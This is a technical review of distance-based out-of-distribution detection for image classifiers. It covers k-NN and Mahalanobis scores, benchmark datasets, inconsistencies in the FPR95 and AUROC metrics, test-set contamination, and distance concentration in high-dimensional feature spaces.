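# Out-of-distribution detection in high-dimensional feature spaces: distance-based methods and the curse of dimensionality

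## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in feature space

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Most research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For these networks, an OOD input is usually a picture of something not on the list. One large family of detectors uses the vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network computes for each picture, and flags a picture if its vector is far from those of the training pictures. Researchers disagree about how well distances work in spaces with that many dimensions, and about the cause when they fail.

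### Why classifiers need a way to reject an input

An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of one among the classes it was trained on, so a network with ten classes has to assign a picture of a mushroom to one of the ten, even if none of them fits. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this to the closed-set assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. This assumption can fail on real streets. A driving system trained on images that contain cars and pedestrians but no kangaroos may mistake a kangaroo for something else or miss it entirely (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*).

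Classifiers often assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They worried that a medical model could keep giving confident diagnoses in cases it should flag for a doctor. A system with a working detector can pass such cases to a person, which Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) expect of a safe system in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also includes OOD detection in the safety assessment of a report on neural networks that it wrote with the company Daedalean.

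Several related fields study nearly the same task. In Salehi and colleagues' classification, open-set recognition holds back some classes of a dataset for testing, novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class, and anomaly detection allows some abnormal examples in the training data. OOD detection usually concerns new classes ("semantic shift") rather than new lighting or style ("covariate shift"). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurry image of a dog as ID, because the blur doesn't change its class.

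### From pixels to features to class scores

Consider a colour image 32 pixels square, the format of the CIFAR datasets. It enters the network as 3,072 numbers. Successive layers transform these until the penultimate layer produces the feature vector $h(x)$, which has 342 entries in DenseNet-101, the network that Ghosal and colleagues trained on CIFAR. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

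$$f_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. With 100 classes, the weights form a 342 by 100 matrix. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing each $e^{f_c(x)}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

The length of a feature vector depends on the network. Sun, Ming and colleagues used 512 features from ResNet-18 on CIFAR and 2,048 from ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022).

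Computing logits from features discards information. A map from 342 numbers to 100 leaves at least 242 independent directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any class score. A detector that reads the feature vector, rather than only the logits, can respond to movement in those directions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, preferred features for a related reason. They considered the softmax outputs overfitted to the training labels, and so liable to show high confidence for inputs far from the training data.

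### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, higher for more familiar inputs, and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. To set $\lambda$, an engineer sorts a set of ID images, say 10,000, by score and places the threshold just above the 500 lowest. The detector then accepts 95% of those images and wrongly rejects the other 5%. The usual measure of a detector's quality, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts at this threshold.

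Choosing the threshold requires no OOD images, which matters because nobody can list in advance what a deployed system will encounter. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier studies tuned other detector settings on the test images, including the OOD ones. Their own benchmark provides separate validation images whose classes do not overlap with the OOD test classes.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

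The k-NN detector of Sun and colleagues is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a finished network without retraining it. It has four steps:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image and divide it by its own length, $z_i = h(x_i)/\lVert h(x_i)\rVert$. Store the results.
2. Do the same for the test image to get $z^*$.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from $z^*$ to every stored vector and sort the distances.
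4. Take the k-th smallest, $r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)}\rVert$, and use $S(x^*) = -r_k(z^*)$ as the score.

Dividing each vector by its length puts all the vectors on a sphere of radius one. The distance between two of them then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, since $\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, and never exceeds 2. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image near the test vector. Sun and colleagues considered ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

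The k-NN method makes no assumption about the shape of the training data in feature space, but it has to store and search the training vectors. For CIFAR with 512 features, the detector keeps 50,000 vectors, or 25.6 million numbers. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet with 2,048 features, it keeps about 2.5 billion numbers. *ReMaD* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that must adapt to new domains, rejects k-NN partly because comparing inputs with the stored vectors takes a lot of computation for large datasets. Fast search libraries reduce this problem, at least on server hardware. Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 milliseconds per ImageNet image with the full training set stored, compared with 7.04 milliseconds for the plain softmax score.

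### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean

The older of the two main distance scores replaces the stored vectors with a summary. Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class, and then a single covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

This matrix records how widely the features scatter around their class means in each direction. The score of a test image is minus its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

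$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance matrix rescales each direction by the variance of the data along it. Suppose the features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. A test vector two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. A vector two units from the mean along the second axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/0.25 = 16, even though both vectors are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

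Classes surely differ in shape, but they share one covariance matrix mostly because there are too few images to estimate one for each class. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that when a class has fewer training samples than there are features, its covariance estimate is rank-deficient and so has no inverse. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few for the 512 features of ResNet-18. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 per class, well short of what a network with 2,048 features needs. Pooling all classes provides enough samples but assumes that every class has the same ellipsoidal shape.

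Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that if the features of every class followed a Gaussian distribution with a common covariance, the resulting class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, so a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Sun and colleagues applied a standard normality test to the features of each class and rejected normality at the 5% level.

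Later comparisons sometimes leave out two refinements of the 2018 detector, so results labeled "Mahalanobis" can come from rather different detectors. The original slightly changed the pixels of each test image to raise its score, and it combined scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD, the plain last-layer score detected 54.51% of the OOD images while accepting 95% of ID images. With both refinements, the detection rate rose to 96.42%.

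*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places the two distance scores at opposite ends of a range, since one models each class as a single ellipsoid and the other compares an input only with nearby stored examples. Both are still in use. *MahaVar* (2026), for instance, starts from the smallest Mahalanobis distance and adds a term for how much the distances to the classes differ, because ID images tend to lie much closer to one class than to the rest.

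Both scores work only if unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In tests on recordings of brain activity, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal or shuffled its channels. When they applied a high-pass filter, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, which means the filtered recordings tended to lie closer to the class means than the clean ones did.

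### Scores read from the class outputs

The main alternative to distance ignores the feature vector and looks only at what the last layer makes of it. The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. For all its overconfidence, it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ID ones, and that is enough to make it useful. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead, here in its simplest form:

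$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Energy differs from softmax confidence because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4, yet the energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Scores like these need no stored training data, so they are natural baselines for distance methods that need it.

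### Benchmark datasets, near and far

Researchers simulate unfamiliar inputs by treating one dataset as in-distribution (ID) and others that share no classes with it as out-of-distribution (OOD). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and much larger images. Zhang and colleagues pair these ID datasets with the following OOD datasets.

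| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, Places365 scenes, and iNaturalist plants and animals. SSB-hard draws on 980 further categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. Datasets with different class lists can still show the same things, so the benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 whose contents also appear in CIFAR.

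Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near-OOD inputs as coming from unseen classes that are semantically similar to the training classes. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style or domain. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard for current methods".

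Ghosal and colleagues averaged their main CIFAR-100 results over Textures, SVHN, Places365 and three other sets of scene images, all of them far-OOD by the benchmark's criteria for CIFAR. A method can therefore do well on that average and still confuse one breed of animal with another.

### The curse of dimensionality and four explanations of failure

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on dynamic programming, a way of solving multi-stage decision problems by working backwards through every possible state. Each extra variable multiplies the number of states. The number of points needed to sample a space grows in the same way. A line of length one needs 100 evenly spaced points for a spacing of about 0.01, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs 10<sup>20</sup>. Statisticians and computer scientists now use the phrase for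 other problems too, including the scarcity of data in large spaces and the difficulty of searching them. In the OOD literature it mostly refers to distance concentration, the tendency of distances to become nearly equal, relative to their size, as dimension grows.

Whether that is what goes wrong in trained networks is contested. The literature offers four explanations:

- Ghosal and colleagues hold that high dimension itself weakens distances, and that the network should learn to rely on a small subspace of its features.
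- A second view blames irrelevant dimensions, which add noise to every distance, and holds that relevant ones do no harm however many there are.
- For *Mahalanobis++* (2025) the trouble lies in feature length, with which Mahalanobis scores can strongly correlate, and related work points to poor estimates of the covariance matrix.
- *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that training on class labels can all but erase the directions that would separate ID from OOD inputs, so that distances on the remaining features have little to measure.

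## Measuring detectors by false positives at a fixed true-positive rate

Researchers on all sides of this dispute mostly cite FPR95 figures as evidence. The measure is simple to compute, but papers define it in two incompatible ways, and the figures depend heavily on the test images.

### From scores to FPR95

With the threshold $\lambda$ at the 5th percentile of the scores of held-out ID inputs, a researcher scores a set of OOD inputs, counts those that reach $\lambda$ and divides by their total number:

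$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{\#\{x \in \text{OOD} : S(x) \geq \lambda\}}{\#\,\text{OOD}}$$

If 3,125 of 10,000 OOD images reach the threshold, FPR95 is 31.25%. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%, while one that scores at random has an FPR95 of 95% because it accepts in-distribution and OOD images at the same rate.

The ID inputs used to set the threshold have to be new to the network, because the network usually fits its training images better than new ones. With the k-NN detector, each training image is also its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. A threshold set on training images would therefore reject more than the intended 5% of new ID inputs.

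### One point on the ROC curve

Here, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, and FPR95 is the FPR at which the TPR reaches 95%.

AUROC, the area under the whole ROC curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for one that assigns scores at random.

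FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently, for instance when their ROC curves cross. ODIN, a common baseline from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax confidence. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Ghosal and colleagues, k-NN had a lower average FPR95 than ODIN (47.21% against 56.39%), but ODIN had a slightly higher AUROC (86.02% against 85.27%).

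Someone responsible for a safety-critical system may reasonably prefer FPR95 to AUROC, because a deployed detector runs at one threshold. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all ID inputs. For an operator who can tolerate one false alarm per 20 ID inputs, FPR95 gives the share of OOD inputs that the detector will accept. But the 95% level is only a convention. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 ID inputs needs the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 99.9%, and FPR95 may be a poor guide to it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) note in their review of the field's metrics, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, that some papers fix the true-positive rate at 80% instead.

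### Two conventions for "positive"

The definition above treats ID as the positive class. Many papers instead treat OOD as positive, much as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. "FPR at 95% TPR" is then the share of ID inputs the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

The two figures can be far apart. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 2.

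| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | ID rejected | OOD accepted | "FPR95" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID (ID positive) | −1.64 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Catch 95% of OOD (OOD positive) | 0.29 | 61% | 5% | 61% |

Both rows use the same detector and data. The OOD scores spread widely, so a few fall well inside the ID range, and catching them means rejecting most ID inputs. AUROC is about 91% under either convention because it measures the share of ID-OOD pairs that are ordered correctly, which doesn't depend on which class is called positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a detector with an AUROC of 84.68% whose false-positive rate was instead higher with ID as the positive class. It accepted 80.14% of OOD inputs when it accepted 95% of ID inputs, but rejected only 46.34% of ID inputs when it caught 95% of OOD inputs.

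Sun et al. and Ghosal et al. treat ID as the positive class, as the ODIN paper did in 2017. *OpenOOD* also treated ID as positive in 2022, but Zhang et al. treat OOD as positive in their description of version 1.5 of the benchmark. They cite the 2016 baseline paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, but Humblot-Renaux et al. list that paper among those that treat ID as positive.

Papers in 2026 still disagreed about which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted OOD inputs as false positives, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph data, counts rejected ID inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, calls OOD the positive class but measures the false-positive rate at the point where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly. Under that definition, the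 rate would be 5% for every detector, so the benchmark presumably reports the rate with ID as the positive class.

Software libraries also differ in which class they treat as positive. The pytorch_ood.utils.metrics module labels OOD inputs as positive, whereas the evaluation code in the detectors library labels ID inputs as positive. Comparing FPR95 figures from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the metric. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula explicitly and sets the threshold from the ID scores.

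### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on how common OOD inputs are, since both use rates computed separately for in-distribution and OOD inputs. However, the frequency of OOD inputs matters a great deal to an operator who has to respond to alarms.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 31.25%. Ghosal and colleagues report this CIFAR-100 average for Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), their method of training a network to rely on a subset of its features.

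| | Inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| OOD | 1,000 | about 688 | about 312 |

Only about 12% of the 5,638 alarms are correct. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise this share to only 17% at this threshold, because the 4,950 false alarms would remain. A stricter limit on false alarms raises it more. In the example with normal distributions, changing the threshold to accept 99% of ID inputs instead of 95% lowers the share of OOD inputs caught from 75% to 63%, but raises the share of alarms that are correct from 13% to 39%.

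Zimek (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, gives an extreme example. A dataset has 10 outliers and a million ordinary points, and a detector ranks the outliers 11th to 20th most suspicious. Its AUROC is 99.999% and its FPR95 is zero, but the first ten cases an investigator opens are all false alarms.

Zimek considers it an advantage that the ROC curve adjusts for unequal group sizes, while *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Both are right, because a measure that ignores the base rate is convenient for comparing detectors but misleading about how useful their alarms will be.

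The usual supplement is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. AUPR has the opposite weakness, because its value depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. A random ranking scores about 1% if 1% of the inputs are OOD and about 50% if half of them are. An AUPR from a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images is therefore a poor guide to performance in a system that rarely receives OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* addresses this by reporting precision-recall results separately for each proportion of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* reports the harmonic mean of two AUPRs, one with ID as the positive class and one with OOD.

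### Percentage points and relative reductions

Ghosal and colleagues' headline result is that SNN "reduces the average FPR95 by 15.96%", which a reader could easily take for a relative reduction. FPR95 fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, which is 15.96 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 34%. Sun and colleagues give both the absolute and relative reductions in one of their comparisons, where switching from a Mahalanobis score to k-NN on the same network lowered FPR95 from 16.52% to 11.07%, which is 5.45 points, or a relative reduction of 33%.

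These two improvements are almost equal in relative terms, but the first is three times as large in percentage points, which determine how many more OOD inputs the detector catches. In the deployment example, the fall from 47.21% to 31.25% means the detector catches about 160 more of the 1,000 OOD inputs, with the same 4,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct rises from about 10% to about 12%.

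### Sampling error and repeated training

An FPR95 figure has sampling error from both the in-distribution and the OOD images. The OOD images contribute the usual standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a rate $p$ and $n$ images. At a rate of 31.25%, that is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 OOD images and 2.3 with 400.

The ID sample contributes error because it sets the threshold. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, demonstrated this using some 530,000 additional house-number images from SVHN as ID data. They split the images into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to calibrate a detector to reject 10% of ID inputs, and estimated the actual rejection rate on the remaining images. The actual rates varied around 10%, closely matching the Beta distribution that theory predicts. By the same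 theory, a threshold meant to reject 5% of ID inputs typically misses that target by about 0.2 percentage points when set from 10,000 images and 0.7 points when set from 1,000.

Novello and colleagues propose "conformal" versions of AUROC and the false-positive rate for safety certification, where overestimating a detector's performance is worse than measuring it imprecisely. These versions correct the measured value so that, with a probability the user chooses, it does not overstate the detector's performance. Novello and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their false positives are rejected ID inputs.

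Variation between training runs can matter more than sampling variation. Two networks with the same design and training data still differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Ghosal and colleagues trained SNN three times on CIFAR-100 and report a spread of ±1.25 points in FPR95, but give none for the methods they compare it with. Zhang and colleagues also trained three networks per method on the smaller datasets, where the first version of the benchmark had used one. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC across the three networks was 0.20 points for k-NN and 2.40 for Mahalanobis distance. Variation of this size could erase a lead of one or two points, but not one of 16.

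For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tested post-hoc methods on pretrained networks from the torchvision library, and the choice of pretrained weights affects the result. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the library's later networks classify ID images more accurately but are significantly worse at OOD detection. They trace the decline to the newer training recipes, including some of their image augmentations. Results reported for the same architecture and library can therefore come from different networks.

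### Averages over unlike datasets

Most papers summarise a detector by its average FPR95 over several OOD datasets. This average depends heavily on which datasets are included, as shown by Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which all come from one network trained in the ordinary way.

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis FPR95 | k-NN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| LSUN | 67.73% | 18.50% |
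| iSUN | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places365 | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% |

The average false-positive rate is almost nine points lower for k-NN than for Mahalanobis distance, although Mahalanobis distance is better on three of the five datasets. Without LSUN, a set of scene images, Mahalanobis distance would have the lower average, at 30.5% against 31.8%. The average is useful in practice only if a deployed system will encounter these five kinds of image equally often, which there is no reason to expect.

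Some datasets are also too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded a resized version of LSUN from their benchmark because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Ghosal and colleagues include that version among the six datasets in their CIFAR-100 average.

A good average FPR95 can also hide near-total failure on individual classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the NINCO test set, calculates FPR95 separately for each of the set's 64 OOD classes. The detector with the best average, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. These figures are rough because each class has only about 92 images, but sampling error cannot explain rates so high.

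Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for every class. They also add pass-or-fail tests made of simple synthetic images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in it. With a different network, a ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black image, the kind a covered or broken camera might produce.

### Settings tuned on stand-in data

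Researchers need stand-ins for the OOD data to choose settings such as the number of neighbours $k$ without using the test images. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, tuned SNN on noise images. How well the settings work on later OOD inputs depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble those inputs.

Zhang and colleagues took their validation images from the same sources as some of their test images. For CIFAR they set aside 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the other classes form one of the near-OOD test sets. For ImageNet they set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. Even though the classes do not overlap, the validation images provide information about the style of the test images that a deployed system would not have.

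### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

A false positive is an error only if the image is really OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| Test set | Share of images that show an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
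| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that ImageNet has under another name. For instance, the Places category "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". Other images happen to include an ImageNet object, such as a plate beside a table knife. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a strict rule that counts an image as ID even if the ID object is only in the background. Counting only the main subject would give lower shares.

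Contamination limits how low FPR95 can go. A detector that rejected every truly OOD image in SSB-hard but treated the contaminated 41.6% like ordinary ID images would accept 95% of those, giving an FPR95 of about 40%. NINCO, the benchmark's other near-OOD set for ImageNet, avoids this problem because every image was checked for ID objects.

The errors also favour weaker networks. In one example, a vision transformer correctly recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and was confident enough to accept the image, which counted as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, so its rejection counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four datasets, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases, and on every dataset it fell further for Mahalanobis distance than for the softmax baseline. Older ImageNet comparisons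 may therefore have understated the advantage of distance methods on strong networks. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two cleaner test sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the latter a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

The opposite mistake is to label a class from the training data as OOD. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports a detector whose AUROC on a set of scanned documents was 32.6%, far worse than chance. Memos had been labeled OOD but were in the training data, so the detector was correct to score them as in-distribution. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%. AUROC also rose from 63.4% to 92.4% for k-NN and from 55.5% to 93.7% for Mahalanobis distance.

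Balachandran derived a warning sign from this case. A leak is likely if a simple classifier given the labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while no detector without labels exceeds an AUROC of 65%. In controlled tests, the sign appeared in 18 of 20 settings with a deliberate leak and in one of 32 without. Among 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, it appeared once, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes this result to the difficulty of that pair rather than a leak.

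### Proposed replacements

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) argues that FPR95 and AUROC measure the wrong thing for object detection, where a network must locate objects before naming them. If the network misses an unknown animal on the road, there is no detection to score, so the miss affects neither measure. The paper instead proposes using metrics from open-set object detection, which count the unknown objects that the network misses.

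Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object more generally that FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so they do not measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores lie. Two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other almost none. The second is riskier to deploy, since a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors.

Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted against the threshold. Lower values are better. Two of their simulated detectors with perfect AUROC have AUTC values of 5.17% and 42.72%.

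AUTC suits distance methods poorly because its value, as its inventors acknowledge, changes when the scores are transformed. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so it must first be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of formula would affect AUTC without changing any of the detector's decisions. The pytorch-ood library computes AUTC, but recent benchmarks such as *OpenMIBOOD* still use AUROC and FPR95.

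Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to setting a new threshold for each OOD dataset, because a deployed system has only one. This objection applies to FPR95 when OOD is the positive class, because the threshold then depends on the OOD scores. When ID is the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID data and is the same for every OOD dataset. In their test of ODIN on CIFAR-10, a threshold chosen for SVHN rejected 18.51% of ID images and accepted 18.51% of SVHN images. With the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ODIN missed 50.92% of SVHN images but 4.30% of Tiny ImageNet images.

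## The view that high dimension itself weakens distances

Database researchers raised this problem more than twenty years before it became a topic in OOD detection. In the 1990s they were building systems that represented each image or document as a long vector and looked up the stored vectors nearest to a query. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) asked whether such a lookup is meaningful if nearly all the stored vectors are about equally far from the query.

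Their worry was practical, because a vector only approximates the object it represents. A colour histogram, for instance, captures only part of what makes two pictures alike, so every distance between histograms contains some error. If that error is larger than the difference in distance between near and far points, chance determines which point comes out nearest. A network's features are also approximations, so the same worry applies to them.

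### The theorem and its condition

Take a query and $n$ data points, all independent of one another, with the data points sharing one distribution. Let $D_1,\dots,D_n$ be the distances from the query to the data points, and let $m$ be the number of dimensions. The theorem has one condition. For some constant $p>0$, the variance of $D^p$ must become negligible relative to its squared mean:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\big(\mathbb{E}[D^p]\big)^2}=0$$

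The ratio is called the relative variance. If it goes to zero, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, however small,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}P\big(D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big)=1$$

In other words, the farthest point is almost certainly no more than, say, 1% farther away than the nearest once $m$ is large enough. In elementary form, the proof takes three steps:

1. Divide each $D_i^p$ by its mean to get $V_i$. Each $V_i$ has mean 1, and its variance is the relative variance, which goes to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, $P(|V_i-1|>\delta)\le\operatorname{Var}(V_i)/\delta^2$, so each $V_i$ gets arbitrarily close to 1 with probability approaching 1.
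2. The chance that at least one of the $n$ values strays from 1 by more than $\delta$ is at most $n$ times the chance for a single value. Since $n$ is fixed, this also goes to zero. The largest and the smallest $V_i$ therefore both approach 1.
3. Their ratio approaches 1 too. $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ is the $p$-th root of that ratio, so it has the same limit.

Beyer and colleagues point out that the proof does not require $m$ to be a number of dimensions. It relies on the condition, which they show many kinds of data meet. Data with independent, identically distributed coordinates meet it, and so does an example built to violate the usual assumptions, in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and each new one varies more than the last. Data on a diagonal line, where all coordinates are equal, do not meet it, because the problem stays one-dimensional as coordinates are added.

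The theorem gives a limit as dimension grows, but not the rate of convergence, which can be slow. One of the paper's examples meets the theorem's condition with independent Gaussian coordinates whose variances shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At 342 dimensions, the distances still vary by about 14% of their mean, as much as they would with 25 independent coordinates of equal variance. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence that distances are nearly equal in any particular network with a fixed number of features.

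### Independent Gaussian coordinates

In the simplest case, the $m$ coordinates of every point are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of $m$ independent terms, with mean $2m$ and variance $8m$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$ times its mean. Taking the square root halves a small relative variation, so the distance itself has a relative spread of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$.

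| Dimensions | Relative spread of distances | Farthest distance divided by nearest, 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | about 6.5 |
| 342 (DenseNet-101 on CIFAR) | 3.8% | about 1.3 |
| 2,048 (ResNet-50 on ImageNet) | 1.6% | about 1.1 |

The last column is an approximation for a typical query. It depends on the dimension and, weakly, on the number of points, since a larger sample has more extreme members. Scaling the vectors to length one, as the k-NN detector does, doesn't prevent distances from becoming similar. For random directions, the relative spread of distances is about $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 2.7% at 342 dimensions and 1.1% at 2,048.

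If features behaved like this, a detector would have to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs by differences of a few per cent in distance.

### Simulations and a set of real images

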